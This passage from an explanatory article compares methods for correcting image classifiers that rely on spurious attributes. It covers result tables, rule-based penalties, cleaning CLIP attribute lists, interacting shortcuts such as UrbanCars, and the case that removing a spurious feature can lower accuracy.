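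| RR-ClArC | attribute, for a sample | 60.5% | 65.4% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| CFKD | a verdict on each generated picture | 63.4% | 84.4% | 36.2% | 66.7% |

CFKD has the highest average, but it worsened results for the worst group on the tissue pictures. The researchers inspected the generated pictures and could not find the reason. CFKD also had an advantage because its teacher, a network trained on a balanced version of the data, gave it information that the other methods never received. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, so a test by an unconnected group would be welcome.

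DFR was at a disadvantage because the researchers gave it no new pictures. In most of the tests, the network already classified all 32 pictures of the balanced set correctly, so DFR could learn little from them. The follicle collection provided 93 pictures per group, and the network had classified 81.6% of them correctly overall. DFR did best of all on this collection. It was also the quickest method to run, so it is probably the best one to try first for a developer who can label a few hundred new pictures.

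Choosing the settings was a serious problem for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many combinations to try. With two validation pictures in a group, the group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a worse setting can easily score higher than a good one by chance. The problem was worst for RR-ClArC, because small changes to its settings had large effects. DFR and group DRO largely avoided the problem because they have few settings to choose.

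The researchers repeated the tests with group labels from clustered heat maps, the technique that had exposed the horse tag. They got usable labels for only five of the nine tests, mostly by drawing the clusters by hand. With these labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the tissue pictures fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below that of the uncorrected network. Labelling a few hundred pictures by eye seems a better use of effort.

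### Forbidding an attribute by rule

Some classifiers describe a picture in named attributes and then classify the description. A developer can correct such a classifier with a general rule instead of labelling pictures one at a time. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, tested this on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in class 1 contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube was always grey in training but could be any colour in testing.

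Their system lists the shape, size, material and colour of each object and passes the list to a second network, which chooses the class. The researchers measured how much each entry contributed to the choice and added a penalty to the training loss whenever "grey" contributed. This one penalty raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%.

Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Each class has the same number of test pictures, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the paper doesn't discuss the fall. One possible cause is that the rule didn't mention class 2's own planted attribute, a small sphere that was always metal in training. When the researchers instead supplied the complete definition of each class, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

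Stammer and colleagues also tried correcting an ordinary image network by training its heat maps to highlight the right objects. Accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%, because the spurious attribute, the colour grey, was on the cube itself. Lettering on a truck presents the same difficulty. A rule such as "never use text" can separate the lettering from the truck if the system represents text as its own attribute. In their experiment, they used an attribute detector trained on fully labelled scenes and simulated the user's feedback. Applying such a rule to photographs of trucks would require a text detector that doesn't itself rely on other parts of the vehicle.

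*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to rules extracted from a network's filters. In its method, NeSyBiCor, the user states which attributes the rules for a class should avoid or include. The method turns these attributes into vectors and retrains the network with a loss that pushes its filters away from the unwanted ones and towards the wanted ones. On scene photographs, the rules extracted after retraining mostly followed the user's constraints, and accuracy fell slightly. A developer should still test the retrained network on edited pictures, because a filter could still respond to an unwanted attribute even if the rules label it as something else.

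### Cleaning the attribute list

Developers often adapt CLIP to a new task with a few pictures per class and a list of attributes added to each class name. A language model asked to describe a mountain bike may list wheels and a handle, but also trees and a road. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, removed the spurious attributes by hand from the lists of two existing methods. They trained on half the classes in four datasets and tested on the other half. Less than 7% of the attributes were spurious, but removing them raised accuracy on the unseen classes from 65.3% to 67.7% for one method and from 66.1% to 67.7% for the other. Telling the language model to focus on the object only reduced the spurious share from 6.1% to 5.8%.

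Their automatic version, Spurious Attribute Probing, needs class labels but no attribute labels. A multimodal language model lists the items it detects in the training pictures and identifies which are part of the object (the core attributes). The method then fits a linear classifier to CLIP's attribute scores. An item that isn't part of the object counts as spurious if its weight is at least as high as that of the lowest-weighted core attribute.

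For "freight truck", the method reported road, traffic light, trees and street. Their average weight was 82%, compared with 55% for all the attributes listed for the class. These weights describe the added linear classifier, so they are only indirect evidence of what CLIP uses. All four attributes are surroundings, but a language model may well classify the lettering as part of the truck, in which case the method would keep it.

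A clean list doesn't prevent the model from learning about roads from the pictures. Tian and colleagues therefore added a second method, Spurious Attribute Shielding, which treats each spurious attribute as a class of its own. For freight trucks, it would generate pictures of roads and traffic lights and train the model to tell them from trucks. The total loss is

loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on telling each class from its spurious attributes

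On ImageNet pictures that didn't show the spurious attributes, the extra loss raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.6% for one widely used method. Accuracy on the full test set rose from 72.5% to 73.8%. Training took about five hours instead of three and a half. Applying the extra loss to only the tenth of the classes that relied most on spurious attributes cut the added time to nine minutes and kept most of the benefit on unseen classes.

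### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Real collections often contain more than one shortcut. When Delzer and Bender clustered heat maps to find the attributes they had planted, some clusters reflected other attributes, such as a black bar that appeared on tissue pictures of only one class and the background colour of the portraits.

Li and colleagues, who also built the carton watermark test, studied this problem with UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each car appears against a city or country background, beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the class 95% of the time, independently of each other. When the researchers gave correction methods labels for only one of these shortcuts, the classifiers tended to rely less on that one and more on the other.

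After a developer balances the backgrounds, the background alone no longer predicts the class, but the object still predicts it correctly 95% of the time. The model can therefore still reduce its training error by relying on the remaining shortcut. A developer who measured only reliance on backgrounds would wrongly conclude that the correction had fully worked.

Labelling both shortcuts helps, but labelling soon becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Two classes and two yes-or-no attributes make eight groups, and in UrbanCars only one picture in 400 has both attributes mismatched with its class. Ten attributes would make 2,048 groups, most of them probably empty. Li and colleagues' method trains a separate head for each known type of shortcut and combines their outputs according to the type of change that a picture seems to show. The developer still has to know which types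 to include. The whole audit is worth repeating after any remedy, including the tests for attributes that caused no trouble before.

### Removal can cost accuracy

Khani and Liang (2021) raise the other main objection in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. They argue that a spurious attribute can stand in for core attributes that the classifier didn't learn from the training pictures.

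As an invented example, suppose that a model has three inputs: a visible cab, a visible load space and text. It should output 1 for a truck and 0 for a car. The only training picture shows a truck from the front, with a cab and text but no load space. Training finds the smallest weights that fit this picture exactly. The cab and text get a weight of 0.5 each if the model can use both, but the cab gets a weight of 1 if the model can't use text.

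| New picture | Correct output | Without text as an input | With text as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered truck from behind | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plain truck from the front | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lettered car | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing text corrects the last two outputs but makes the first one worse, because the model never learned that a load space indicates a truck. The effect on overall accuracy depends on how common each kind of picture is. Khani and Liang work out exactly which groups gain and lose accuracy for linear models that have more input features than training examples and no noise in the labels. They show that removal can lower accuracy even when the attribute is equally common in every class, and can make a model more sensitive to other spurious attributes. Their experiments on celebrity faces and toxic comments gave similar results for non-linear models.

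The argument applies when the training pictures leave the weights of some core attributes undetermined. A few trucks photographed from behind would teach the model about load spaces, so it would no longer need text as a substitute. If labelled pictures are scarce, Khani and Liang suggest using the text-dependent model to label many unlabelled pictures. A second model then learns from those labels, but its output must not depend on text.

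Correcting for a spurious attribute can lower measured accuracy without making the classifier worse at recognising the object itself. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that in several ImageNet classes, such as "puck", the object often lies outside the cropped test picture. The classifier had been recognising those pictures from their surroundings, and SpuFix turned some of these correct answers into errors. Reporting accuracy separately for each group, and checking that the object is visible, would distinguish such cases from real harm.

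### When to leave the attribute in use

Neuhaus and colleagues note that people also use context, and call a spurious feature "harmful" only if it can make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. Even a harmful feature can be tolerable if the correlation is stable where the classifier will be used, nobody gains by breaking it, and errors have minor consequences.

Stability matters because a classifier keeps the probabilities it learned. In the earlier example, 75% of trucks and 10% of cars had text on them, so a vehicle with text was a truck 88% of the time. If advertising on cars became more common and half of them carried text, that figure would fall to 60%, but the classifier would still treat text as strong evidence for a truck.

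A haulage firm that sorts photographs of its own yard could reasonably leave the classifier alone. The firm decides what to paint on its trucks, no driver benefits from a misfiled photograph, and a clerk can correct one in seconds. The classifier would be harder to leave alone in a toll camera that charges trucks more than cars. Truck owners could save money by painting over their lettering, and the bakery would pay too much each time its car went past.
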